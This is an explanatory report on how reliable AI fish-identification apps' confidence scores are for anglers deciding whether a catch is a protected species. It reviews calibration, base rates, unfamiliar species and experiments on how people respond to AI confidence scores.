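The program fits a and b to the marked clips. In the guide's example, a "Species A" label with a score above 0.897 has at least a 0.95 probability of being right. That cutoff applies only to that species in that set of recordings. *A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (Thompson, Ducey and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a separate threshold for each species.

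BirdNET scores each species separately and can report several in the same three seconds, so its scores don't have to add up to one as softmax shares do. The method of converting them would also work for photographs. Experts could check a few hundred fish that an app had labelled "mangrove jack" and fit a curve for that label alone. Villon and colleagues took a simpler approach with reef fish, setting a minimum score for each species and marking anything below it "unsure". This cut the overall rate of wrong labels from 22% to 2.98%.

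### Species the classifier doesn't know

Even a well-calibrated score covers only the species on the classifier's list. The Queensland Government's app can recognise 20 species. If red bass isn't one of them, the app can't suggest it even as the second most likely match, and the score for mangrove jack doesn't include the possibility that the fish is a red bass, which is the species an angler most needs to rule out.

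Longer lists don't remove the problem. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reviews several leading wildlife classifiers, including one with about 2,000 categories, and concludes that none can detect when an animal is from outside its training data. Fishbrain's commercial fishing app suggests species even for a photograph with no fish in it, partly by drawing on the user's earlier catches, according to the company's *Fish Identification just got even faster*.

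Developers can add an "unknown" answer, but it is imperfect. Córdova, da Silva Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Recognition*, tested three methods on North Sea fish filmed on a conveyor belt. They trained each method on plaice, sole, gurnard and dab, then tested it on those and other species. The best method finds the new fish's closest match among the training images, then its closest match from a second species, and divides the first distance by the second. A ratio near one means the fish resembles two species almost equally, so the method answers "unknown".

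The researchers ran the test five times with different unfamiliar species. The method gave 6% to 33% of the unfamiliar fish the name of a known species, depending on the run. In the worst run, it labelled 35 whiting as gurnard, and most of its mistakes were on fish that looked like one of the four known species or had similar colours. An "unknown" option may therefore fail where look-alike species have different rules. The method also rejected six to nine of the 23 sole in each run, although it had trained on sole.

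A low score may warn that a species was not in the classifier's training data. *Integrating portable qPCR and image recognition to combat illegal trade* describes a classifier that identifies sharks and rays from graphs of how their DNA melts. It was 99% accurate on species it was trained on, and its average confidence fell to 52% on species it was not. Because 52% is an average, some untrained species could still have scored highly, and scores for photographs may behave differently from scores for DNA graphs.

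### Poor photographs and young fish

Accuracy usually drops when new images differ from the training images. Camera-trap researchers often measure it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its animals that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports that a British camera-trap model had a macro-F1 of 0.958 on images similar to its training set and 0.850 on unfamiliar ones. After its developers adjusted its score thresholds using the familiar images, its macro-F1 on unfamiliar images fell to 0.837.

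*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.991 to 0.902, for a model that identifies African wildlife. Part of the drop may come from differences in testing, because the first figure uses images already cropped to the animal, while the second also counts failures to find the animal.

High scores on familiar images are weak evidence of how well a model will perform on unfamiliar ones. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), a UK wildlife model's average score for each category was between 0.95 and 0.99, but the developers calculated those averages on the dataset they had used to build the model. They caution that a detector "can be confidently wrong".

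An angler's photo might be unfamiliar to the model if the fish is half hidden by a hand, shining under a deck light or lying in a bucket. Córdova and colleagues blamed some of their errors on debris, overlapping fish and unusual positions. Their model identified some belly-up rays as plaice, probably because the training set contained many pale, belly-up plaice.

Identification may also be less reliable for young fish if most of the training photographs show adults. Fishbrain gives the example of greater amberjack in the Gulf of Mexico, which closely resemble lesser amberjack when small. Under the rules it quotes, an angler may keep five lesser amberjack between 14 and 22 inches long, but only one greater amberjack of at least 34 inches. A 20-inch greater amberjack mislabeled as a lesser amberjack would fall within the lesser amberjack's size limits, so measuring it would not reveal the mistake.

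### What an accuracy claim leaves out

Fishbrain says its accuracy is between the high 80s and low 90s percent for most species. On its *Fish Identifier* page, the company also advertises a "99% accuracy rate in detecting the top 5 species". It doesn't explain how it tested either claim. The second seems to mean that the correct species is among the first five suggestions, which is much easier than putting it first. If the photo showed a greater amberjack, a list with lesser amberjack first and greater amberjack fourth would count as a success.

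Neither figure shows how the app performs on a particular pair of look-alikes. Suppose a classifier covers 20 species and identifies 19 of them correctly 98% of the time, and the other, red bass, only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of photographs of each species, its average accuracy is 96.1%. A test with fewer red bass would give a higher average.

The same thing happens with real fish. When Córdova and colleagues tested their best method only on species it had been trained on, it mislabelled three of 160 fish. Two of those three were among the only 13 dab in the test, and the method labelled both as plaice. Magaldi and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate overall on its validation images, but its F1 score was 0.42 for honey badgers and 0.49 for pottos, which are small nocturnal primates.

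The species that a model identifies poorly are often those with few training images. *FISHER* (2026) describes a fish dataset in which 20 species supply more than half of the training images, while 3,233 species have fewer than ten images each and together supply 16%. Protected species may well be in the second group, since people encounter rare fish less often and are supposed to release them quickly.

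### Adding probabilities when the law covers a group

An angler often needs to know whether a fish belongs to a protected group, and the exact species may not matter. During Queensland's closures for coral reef fin fish, for example, a classifier might give these shares:

| Possible species | Share | Status during the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 40% | Open |
| Species 2 | 25% | Closed |
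| Species 3 | 20% | Closed |
| Species 4 | 15% | Closed |

The top label is an open species, but the three closed species add up to 60%. If these percentages are accurate, the fish is probably illegal to keep. An app that looked up the rules only for the top label would give the wrong advice.

Grouping can also make a decision easier. In one test, Magaldi and colleagues' classifier had to raise an alarm for primates approaching farmland but ignore goats. It named the animal correctly in 86% of the 146 videos but made the right alarm decision in about 97%, because confusing one primate with another didn't change whether the alarm should sound.

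An angler or a developer needs all the shares to add them, and an app that displays only the top label hides the rest. The lower shares may also be less reliable, because the usual ECE measures only the top score. A developer who wants to display "probably protected, 60%" should test that combined figure against real catches.

### The same label on two reefs

The chance that a label is right also depends on the base rate, the share of each species among the fish that people actually catch there at that time of year. Take an open species A and a protected look-alike B, and suppose anglers catch nothing else. The app labels 97% of A correctly, but it also labels 20% of B as "A". For every 2,000 fish, the results on two reefs would be:

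| | Reef where B is 5% of the catch | Reef where B is 40% of the catch |
|---|---|---|
| A in the catch | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| B in the catch | 100 | 800 |
| A labelled "A" | 1,843 | 1,164 |
| B labelled "A" | 20 | 160 |
| Labels of "A" that are right | 98.9% | 87.9% |

The classifier is equally good on both reefs, and if it uses only the photograph, the screen may show "A, 92%" on both. But the label clears the 95.2% threshold only on the first reef. On the second, about one in eight fish labelled "A" is protected.

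The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A fish of species A is 4.85 times (0.97 / 0.20) as likely to be labeled "A" as a fish of species B. On the first reef, A outnumbers B by 19 to 1, so the label raises the odds that a fish is A to about 92 to 1. On the second reef, it raises them from 1.5 to 1 to only about 7.3 to 1. A threshold of 95.2% requires odds of 20 to 1, so a fish labeled "A" meets it only where B makes up less than about 19.5% of the catch.

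This calculation treats the label as the only evidence. The score is also evidence if labels scored at 99% are right more often than those scored at 70%. Anything the angler can see on the fish is evidence too.

### How location can help

An app with access to the user's location can build the base rate into its score. Suppose its developers trained it on equal numbers of A and B, and its 92% is well calibrated for that mixture. The app can multiply each species' score by its share of the local catch, divide by its share of the training images, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. On the reef where B is 5% of the catch, 92% becomes 99.5%. Where B is 40%, it becomes 94.5%, just below the threshold. These figures are higher than those in the table because they are calculated from the score as well as the label.

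Finding out what people really catch is difficult because records that anglers log with the app's help will repeat its mistakes. If the app often labels species B as species A, the records will make B look rarer than it is. Fishbrain's use of earlier catches has a similar weakness, since someone who has logged many mangrove jack may be more likely to see that name suggested for a red bass.

A simpler approach is to remove species that don't occur locally. BirdNET can build a species list for a location and week from eBird, a database of bird sightings. Fishbrain narrows its suggestions using the phone's location or the body of water the user selects. Filtering by location helps when a look-alike lives on another continent, but not when both species share a reef.

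Filtering can also raise a score misleadingly. If a filter wrongly removed red bass from the three-fish example, the other two shares would grow, and mangrove jack would rise from 84% to 95.3%. The label would clear the 95.2% threshold only because the app had ruled out the protected fish. The Idaho officials who mistook a grizzly for a black bear had also cited its location. Giving an unexpected species a small share of the catch, rather than zero, at least keeps it on the list.

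## Whether seeing a confidence score helps people decide when to trust a label

Calibrating an app's scores achieves little if anglers ignore the scores or react to them badly. Since 2020, researchers have tested how people react by showing confidence scores to only some participants, or by showing high scores to some and low scores to others. None of these experiments involved anglers, and only a few used pictures of animals. Their results also conflict, partly because they measured different outcomes.

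### Three outcomes a score might improve

Trust calibration is the easiest outcome to improve. It is how closely a person's trust in a label matches the label's chance of being right. If an app's scores are informative, calibration improves when users rely more on a label scored 95% than on one scored 60%.

Appropriate reliance is harder to improve. It improves only when users accept more of the right labels, or reject more of the wrong ones, than they would without the score. Joint accuracy, which is how often a person using the AI gets the answer right, is even harder to improve. Ideally, it is higher than the accuracy of either the person or the AI alone.

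Suppose an app labels 100 fish "mangrove jack", giving half of them a score of 90% and the other half 60%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated. Two anglers, a novice and a more skilled one, each follow the app at 90% and their own judgement at 60%:

| | Right, of 50 fish scored 90% | Right, of 50 fish scored 60% | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| App alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Novice alone | 40 | 25 | 65 |
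| Novice using the score | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Skilled angler alone | 43 | 43 | 86 |
| Skilled angler using the score | 45 | 43 | 88 |

Both anglers trust the app more when it is more likely to be right. The skilled angler using the app is more accurate than either would be alone. The novice also does better with the app than without it, but would have done even better by accepting every label regardless of its score.

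A low confidence score is a reason for anglers to prefer their own answer only if they are more accurate than the app on fish with that score. Let a be the share of a group of fish that the app identifies correctly, h the share that the angler does, and b the share that both do. Only the app is right on a − b of the fish, and only the angler is right on h − b. If there are only two possible species and a is larger than h, the app is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, even if its score is low. Anglers often won't be more accurate on low-scoring fish, because the glare or odd angle that makes the app less accurate can make people less accurate too.

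Researchers often try to increase people's trust in AI advice, assuming that people and AI will then perform better together. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau ask whether distrust might sometimes be more helpful, since AI makes mistakes.

### Scores that changed trust but not decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which trust calibration improved but accuracy did not. The researchers recruited 72 people online to guess whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They completed 20 practice cases and then 40 more. In each of those 40, they made their own guess, saw information from the AI, and then chose between the two answers.

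Half the participants saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores closely matched the model's accuracy. Participants who saw the score chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80% and, if anything, less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see the score relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level.

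Showing the score did not improve final accuracy. Like the novice angler, participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. Overall, they were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, they already seldom disagreed with it, so the extra trust changed few answers. Their own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low, so relying on them instead did not help.

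Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that confidence scores affected people's beliefs more than their behavior. Their 1,224 online participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. All participants saw a model's confidence scores, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 for some and from 0.8 to 1 for others. The researchers also told participants the model's accuracy in earlier tests (60% or 90%) and, halfway through the 40 cases, its accuracy so far (55% or 95%).

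In the last 20 cases, all participants saw the same predictions, of which 16 were right. Those who saw high scores thought the predictions were more likely to be right, by 0.56 standard deviations, but didn't switch to the model's answer more often. Seeing higher accuracy in the first 20 cases did increase switching, by 0.75 standard deviations.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold. If so, a score can change belief without changing behaviour. For example, an angler who must be 95.2% sure before keeping a fish would release it whether the score was 70% or 85%. Rechkemmer and Yin also suspect that participants used the score as an anchor when reporting their belief, because both were numbers from 0 to 1, so the score's effect on belief may be smaller than it looks.

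*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Barbosa and colleagues that used pictures of animals to test whether showing people the probability a classifier gave each category would help them calibrate their trust. The study found no significant improvement, especially where the animals were hard to tell apart, and the probabilities made people more sceptical in some cases.

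In an earlier online survey, *Exploring the impact of classification probabilities on users' trust in ambiguous instances* (2021), people agreed more with the model's wrong answers than with its right ones in ambiguous cases, possibly because they and the model were misreading the same features. If an app mistakes a red bass for a mangrove jack because that particular fish looks like a jack, the angler will probably find the label convincing.

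### Scores that changed accuracy

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports that showing an AI's confidence can help when the classifier is good and do harm when it is poor. The 135 online participants sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then learned the correct answer. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

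Showing confidence scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. The changes in accuracy are smaller than the changes in odds. If people were right 80% of the time without the scores (odds of 4 to 1), a 14% increase in the odds would take them to about 82% accuracy, and a 23% decrease would take them to about 75%.

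When participants saw confidence scores, they relied more on the worst classifier, though they should have relied on it less. The odds that they would change their first answer rose by 56% for the worst classifier and fell by 30% for the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's scores misled people because they were also the least well calibrated. They couldn't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration, because the same classifier had both.

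Participants in the confidence group also saw more answers. They saw all 16 categories, shaded darker green for likelier answers, while the others saw only the top answer. Seeing the runner-up may explain some of the benefit with the best classifier, and seeing several bad suggestions at once may explain some of the harm with the worst.

Of these experiments, the one in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) most closely resembles using a species app. In it, 201 people recruited online named the plant or animal in 32 photographs by choosing from six labels. They answered once without help and again after seeing the AI's labels in ranked order. Half of them also saw a probability and a coloured bar beside each label, from green for high probabilities to red for low ones. Both groups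 saw the lower-ranked labels, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the probabilities and bars.

Participants were right 36% of the time without help, 52% with the AI's ranked labels, and 57% when they also saw the probabilities. The probabilities therefore improved people's use of the AI, but on average participants still did slightly worse than if they had always chosen its top label, which would have been right 59% of the time.

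Most of the gain came from plants, which participants knew less about. Accuracy on plants was 53% with probabilities and 46% without. On animals it was 63% and 59%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Seeing probabilities made people who said they knew little about animals more confident in their animal answers, and made those who said they knew a lot less confident. This brought both groups' confidence closer to their actual performance, although the study relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge.

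For five of the 32 photographs, the AI's five suggestions didn't include the right answer, so the researchers added it as a sixth option with a probability below 1%. A fishing app can't add the right answer when the species is missing from its list.

### People who overrode the AI well

An earlier experiment with the same kind of distorted photographs found that people used AI advice very well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people classify 256 images, 192 of them with an AI's shaded suggestions already on the screen. Even people with the least accurate classifier did better with its help than either they or the classifier did alone. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right.

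The researchers offer three explanations. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. Participants also had to rate their own confidence as low, medium or high with every answer, which may have made them think harder. Finally, they saw the correct answer after every image, so they could learn when the AI tended to fail.

The study doesn't show that the confidence display was responsible, because every participant who received AI advice saw it. Its test for automation bias was also easy to pass, since participants only had to differ from a hypothetical person who always accepted the AI's answer. They did, but Skitka's students, who followed about four of six wrong directives on average, would have passed a similar test. The strong joint accuracy is better evidence that participants used the advice well.

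### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Making confidence scores more accurate through calibration may make little difference to users. Nizri and colleagues gave 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve borrowers. Calibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the model or how closely their decisions followed its predictions. Deliberately distorting the calibrated probabilities did bring decisions closer to the predictions.

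This is less surprising given that each person saw only 20 cases, too few to notice that a model's confidence scores were off by several points. Calibration can still protect people who act directly on the score, such as an angler who compares it with a threshold, even if it doesn't increase their trust in the app.

People can also resist a confident answer because of what it implies. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "truth") and answered on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

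Participants rated accounts that the AI called lies an average of 19.4 points more truthful than the AI did, but rated accounts it called true only about five points less truthful. The gap for "lie" verdicts grew as the AI became more confident. The scale itself produces some of this growth, because someone who always left the slider at zero would be five points away from a verdict of −5 but 45 points away from one of −45. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap for "truth" verdicts didn't change reliably with confidence.

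Participants' corrections made the accurate AI's results worse. Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the chance of rating a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate AI alone scored 0.90, and people using it scored 0.76. People who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its verdicts. The researchers also point to people's tendency to assume honesty and to the social consequences of accusing someone of lying.

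In *AI, Take the Wheel*, by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), teams of trivia players who saw AI answers did better than either the people or the AI alone, but the confidence scores helped little. The researchers ran tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams, with 16 AI systems as possible teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided what to submit. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more often than if they had always picked the better of the two AI answers.

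An AI's confidence score only weakly predicted whether teams switched to its answer. Working from video recordings, one of the researchers attributed 54.8% of revisions to agreement between the AIs, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 2.2% to confidence scores. The revisions attributed to confidence scores were right about half the time. When people and AI disagreed, using the model's confidence to choose between their answers was barely better than chance. A score can therefore be informative across all questions but unhelpful on the ones where a person needs help choosing.

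One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had built the two systems, so their percentages were not necessarily comparable. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

Teams also got better at judging the AIs. When the two AI answers differed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. But they were still vulnerable to false confirmation. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so current systems would probably be right more often.

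### Why the results differ

Results depend a good deal on how skilled participants are relative to the AI. People who know less than the AI can improve by moving towards its answers, as Subramanian and colleagues' participants did with plants, but this alone won't make them more accurate than the AI. For that, they need to be right in cases where it is wrong. Gor and colleagues made this more likely by commissioning questions that suited the different strengths of people and AI. People recognising distorted everyday objects, such as chairs and dogs, had a similar advantage because they had seen these objects all their lives. However, skill helps only if people judge it correctly. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection study tended to rate themselves above even the accurate AI, although people generally detect lies at about chance level.

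Feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI, but doesn't guarantee better decisions. Participants in both distorted-image experiments saw the right answer after every image, yet in the 2023 study the confidence display made people using the worst classifier less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also gave feedback after every case and found no gain in accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin gave only a summary after 20 cases, which may be why their participants focused so much on that single figure.

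The stakes in these experiments were low. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a right answer and deducted two for a wrong one, while Rechkemmer and Yin offered a $1 bonus based on one randomly chosen case. The trivia players wanted to win, but they lost only the points for that question when they answered wrong. None of the experiments had a penalty comparable to the fine for keeping a protected fish. Such a fine could make people more careful or more inclined to rely on an official app.

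Display format, which ranged from shades of green to sliders and percentages, probably matters as well. The range of scores each person saw is another important difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants saw scores from about 50% to 100%, so a low score stood out. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only low or only high scores, so they had less reason to treat one prediction differently from the next. The same may be true for users of an app that gives nearly every fish a score above 90%.

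Other information about each prediction may not work as well as a confidence score. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine people a chart explaining how each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction, but no confidence score. The participants relied on the AI about as much when its confidence was low as when it was high. An experiment this small is only weak evidence against explanations, and Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers.

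### What carries over to an angler

The result most likely to carry over is that anglers will rely more on a label with a high score than on one with a low score, at least if the app's scores vary noticeably from fish to fish. Whether this improves their identifications will depend on what they already know. Subramanian and colleagues' experiment suggests that percentages beside several possible species could help people who know little about them, but the five-point gain came from 32 photographs and an AI that was right only 59% of the time, so it shouldn't be used to forecast the gain from a fishing app.

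An angler can get information that the AI doesn't have, which most of the participants couldn't. People in the image experiments saw the same picture as the AI, while an angler can turn the fish over and look for the pit in front of its eye. The pit can settle whether the fish is a red bass, provided the angler knows to look for it. Having extra information isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues told some participants a person's marital status and hid it from the model, and this made no significant difference to the participants' final accuracy. But marital status added little, since the model was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it.

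Anglers can also release a fish without identifying it, an option most participants didn't have. In most of the experiments, people who rejected the AI's answer had to give another one, so rejecting a wrong answer helped only if they could supply the right one. In the earlier example, 20 of the 50 fish scored at 60% were not mangrove jack. If those 20 were protected, and the losses were $1,000 for keeping a protected fish and $50 for releasing a legal one, keeping all 50 would cost $20,000 and releasing them all would cost $1,500. A low score can therefore help even a novice who could never identify fish better than the app does. At those losses, releasing the fish scored at 90% would also be cheaper than keeping them, though by less.

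The learning seen in some of these experiments is less likely to happen on a boat, because nobody tells an angler whether the last label was right, and a released fish can't be checked later. An angler who has used an app 50 times without trouble may believe it was right every time, even though none of the labels were confirmed. Since observed accuracy influenced Rechkemmer and Yin's participants more than the scores did, that belief could outweigh a low confidence score on the screen.

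The lie-detection results may apply to labels that anglers don't want to see. A confident "red bass" label means giving up a fish the angler hoped to keep, so the angler might look harder for reasons to reject it than to reject a "mangrove jack" label. This is a guess, because giving up a fish is different from accusing someone of lying.

Confidence scores from different apps may not be comparable, so when two apps give different names for the same fish, the one with the higher percentage isn't necessarily right. Agreement between the apps is better evidence, but it is weaker than it was in the trivia tournaments if both apps learned from similar photographs or if neither has red bass on its list of species.

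## Relying on a score that is too high or too low

An overconfident score leads to over-reliance because it makes a doubtful label look safe. Suppose an app shows 97% for each of 100 fish, but only 90 of the labels are right and the other ten fish are protected. An angler who keeps any fish scored above 95.2% keeps them all. At $1,000 for each protected fish kept and $50 for each legal fish released, this costs $10,000, while releasing all 100 would have cost $4,500. An underconfident score leads to under-reliance. If the app shows 85% for each of 100 fish, but 98 of the labels are right and the other two fish are protected, the same angler releases them all. This costs $4,900, while keeping them would have cost $2,000.

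The angler applies the threshold correctly both times, but the score is misleading. People could avoid these losses by noticing that scores are too high or too low and adjusting for it. Several experiments have tested whether people do this, though with city photographs, moving dots and trivia rather than fish identification.

### Scores that are ten points off

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people recruited online whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people got 65.1% of the photographs right. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence score was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and score, and then answered again. They practised on ten photographs before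 the 30 that counted, and nobody told them which answers were right.

| AI's average score | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

The figures in the third column are high partly because they seem to include photographs where the participant had already chosen the AI's answer, so the differences between groups are more informative. People who saw inflated scores switched to more wrong answers but no more right ones. People who saw deflated scores switched to fewer right answers and were no better at avoiding wrong ones. Participants lost about 39% of the benefit of using the AI when the average score was ten points too high, and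 about 45% when it was ten points too low.

After the practice photographs, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated. Only 12 of the 42 people who saw scores that were too low and 11 of the 42 who saw scores that were too high chose correctly, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing. Most thought the scores were about right. They could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with their own answers, about a third of which were wrong.

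### Telling people that the score is off

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each participant which kind of AI they had and explained what that meant. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and an accuracy summary at the end. About three-quarters of the people with miscalibrated AIs now identified the problem correctly, but their final answers improved no more than those of people in the first experiment.

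With the overconfident AI, participants switched to its wrong answers less often (31.6%, down from 41.3%), but they also more often failed to switch to its right answers (80.4%, up from 73.2%). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference well within chance. With the underconfident AI, participants' choices did not change reliably. These participants had in effect learned that the AI was more accurate than its scores indicated, yet they rated its predictions as less trustworthy than people in the first experiment had, apparently because they took the inaccurate scores as a sign that the answers were unreliable too.

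The explanation may have encouraged this. It gave the example of an overconfident AI that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People also received the explanation and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them made people more suspicious.

For every 100 answers from the overconfident AI, the extra information prevented roughly three switches to wrong answers and five switches to right ones. That barely affects accuracy at naming cities, but it would be a good trade for an angler who loses 20 times as much by keeping a protected fish as by releasing a legal one. A warning that an app's scores run high could therefore be worth giving even if it makes people too cautious.

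### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to correct a misleading score much more precisely if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and a score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right 50 times, with immediate feedback and a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the scores meant.

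The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but the scores that went with right and wrong answers differed:

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
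| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the overconfident condition, participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They also accepted 92% of its right answers in the last ten, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. The best strategy was to accept the AI's answer only when its score was above about 75%, and most participants came close to doing this.

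Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model based on log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, higher probabilities have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. If c is the score on the screen and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, the model is

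log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences between scores. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes every score at face value. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w, making larger changes when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

A score of 50% makes the last term zero, so only b matters. At the start of the overconfident condition, b was 0.62, so people treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9, and they treated the same score as a 13% chance. Over the same period, w rose from around 0.5 to nearly 3, so people still treated an answer with a score of 90% as almost certain to be right. Baseline trust fell faster after the AI's mistakes than it rose after its successes.

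The reversed condition was much harder. Even in the last 20 trials, 44% of participants were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average w in the model was 0.01, which suggests that they had stopped responding to the score but had not worked out that they should read it backwards. Those who did learn to read it backwards ended with an average w of −2.15.

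A fishing app is unlikely to have reversed scores overall, but it could have them for one pair of look-alikes. If red bass isn't on the app's list, a sharp photograph of a red bass might get a high score as a mangrove jack, while a blurred photograph of a real mangrove jack gets a low one. An angler who trusted high scores more would then do worse, and these results suggest that many people would not notice this even with feedback on every fish.

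### What an angler could learn

The dot experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so cleanly that someone who knew the pattern could correctly judge whether the AI was right 97% of the time. About 25 of the 50 answers were wrong, and participants found out about every mistake. Anglers encounter far fewer mistakes and rarely find out about them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without feedback. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received an AI's advice on five of them. The AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about. Some students learned the correct answer after each question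 and others never did.

| How the AI gave advice | Feedback | Students persuaded by an AI that had been right | Students persuaded by an AI that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer | No | 19% | 16% |

The differences between the last two columns could be due to chance for both groups without feedback. Those students had no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one, or at least didn't act on any clues they noticed. The one-line answer is closer to a species label, and the conversation is closer to asking a chatbot about a fish. The students saw no confidence scores, so the experiment shows how people learn about an adviser in general. Learning what an adviser's 80% or 95% means should take more evidence.

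Even an angler who could confirm the species of every fish would be slow to notice that the scores were wrong. On the first reef in the earlier two-reef example, the app mislabeled a protected fish as the legal species once in every 100 fish. An angler who caught 50 fish there would have about a 60% chance of never seeing this mistake. Ordinary overconfidence is also hard to detect in a small sample. If an app shows 95% but is right only 85% of the time, about 18% of anglers who checked 20 labels would find at most one mistake, which is what they would expect from an accurate score.

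Anglers may also find it easier to discover that an app is overconfident than that it is underconfident. Someone who keeps a fish may later learn from a friend, a fishmonger or an officer that the label was wrong, though by then a protected fish may be dead. Nobody corrects an angler who releases a fish because of a low score, so that angler could go on believing an underconfident app indefinitely.

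An angler's sense of how far to trust the scores can also become outdated. Queensland has already retrained its model for ten species, and such an update may change how often a given score is right. Someone who has learned that identifications scored at 90% are right about 75% of the time will keep discounting the scores after the developers correct them, and will release fish that they could have kept. If an update instead makes the scores too high, anglers with long experience of the old version may trust the new one too much.

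*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on changes during use. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence scores. For each answer, they bet up to ten cents on whether the AI was right, then saw the result. For one group, the scores were informative throughout. For another, the AI gave five confident wrong answers after the first ten questions, then went back to normal for the remaining 45.

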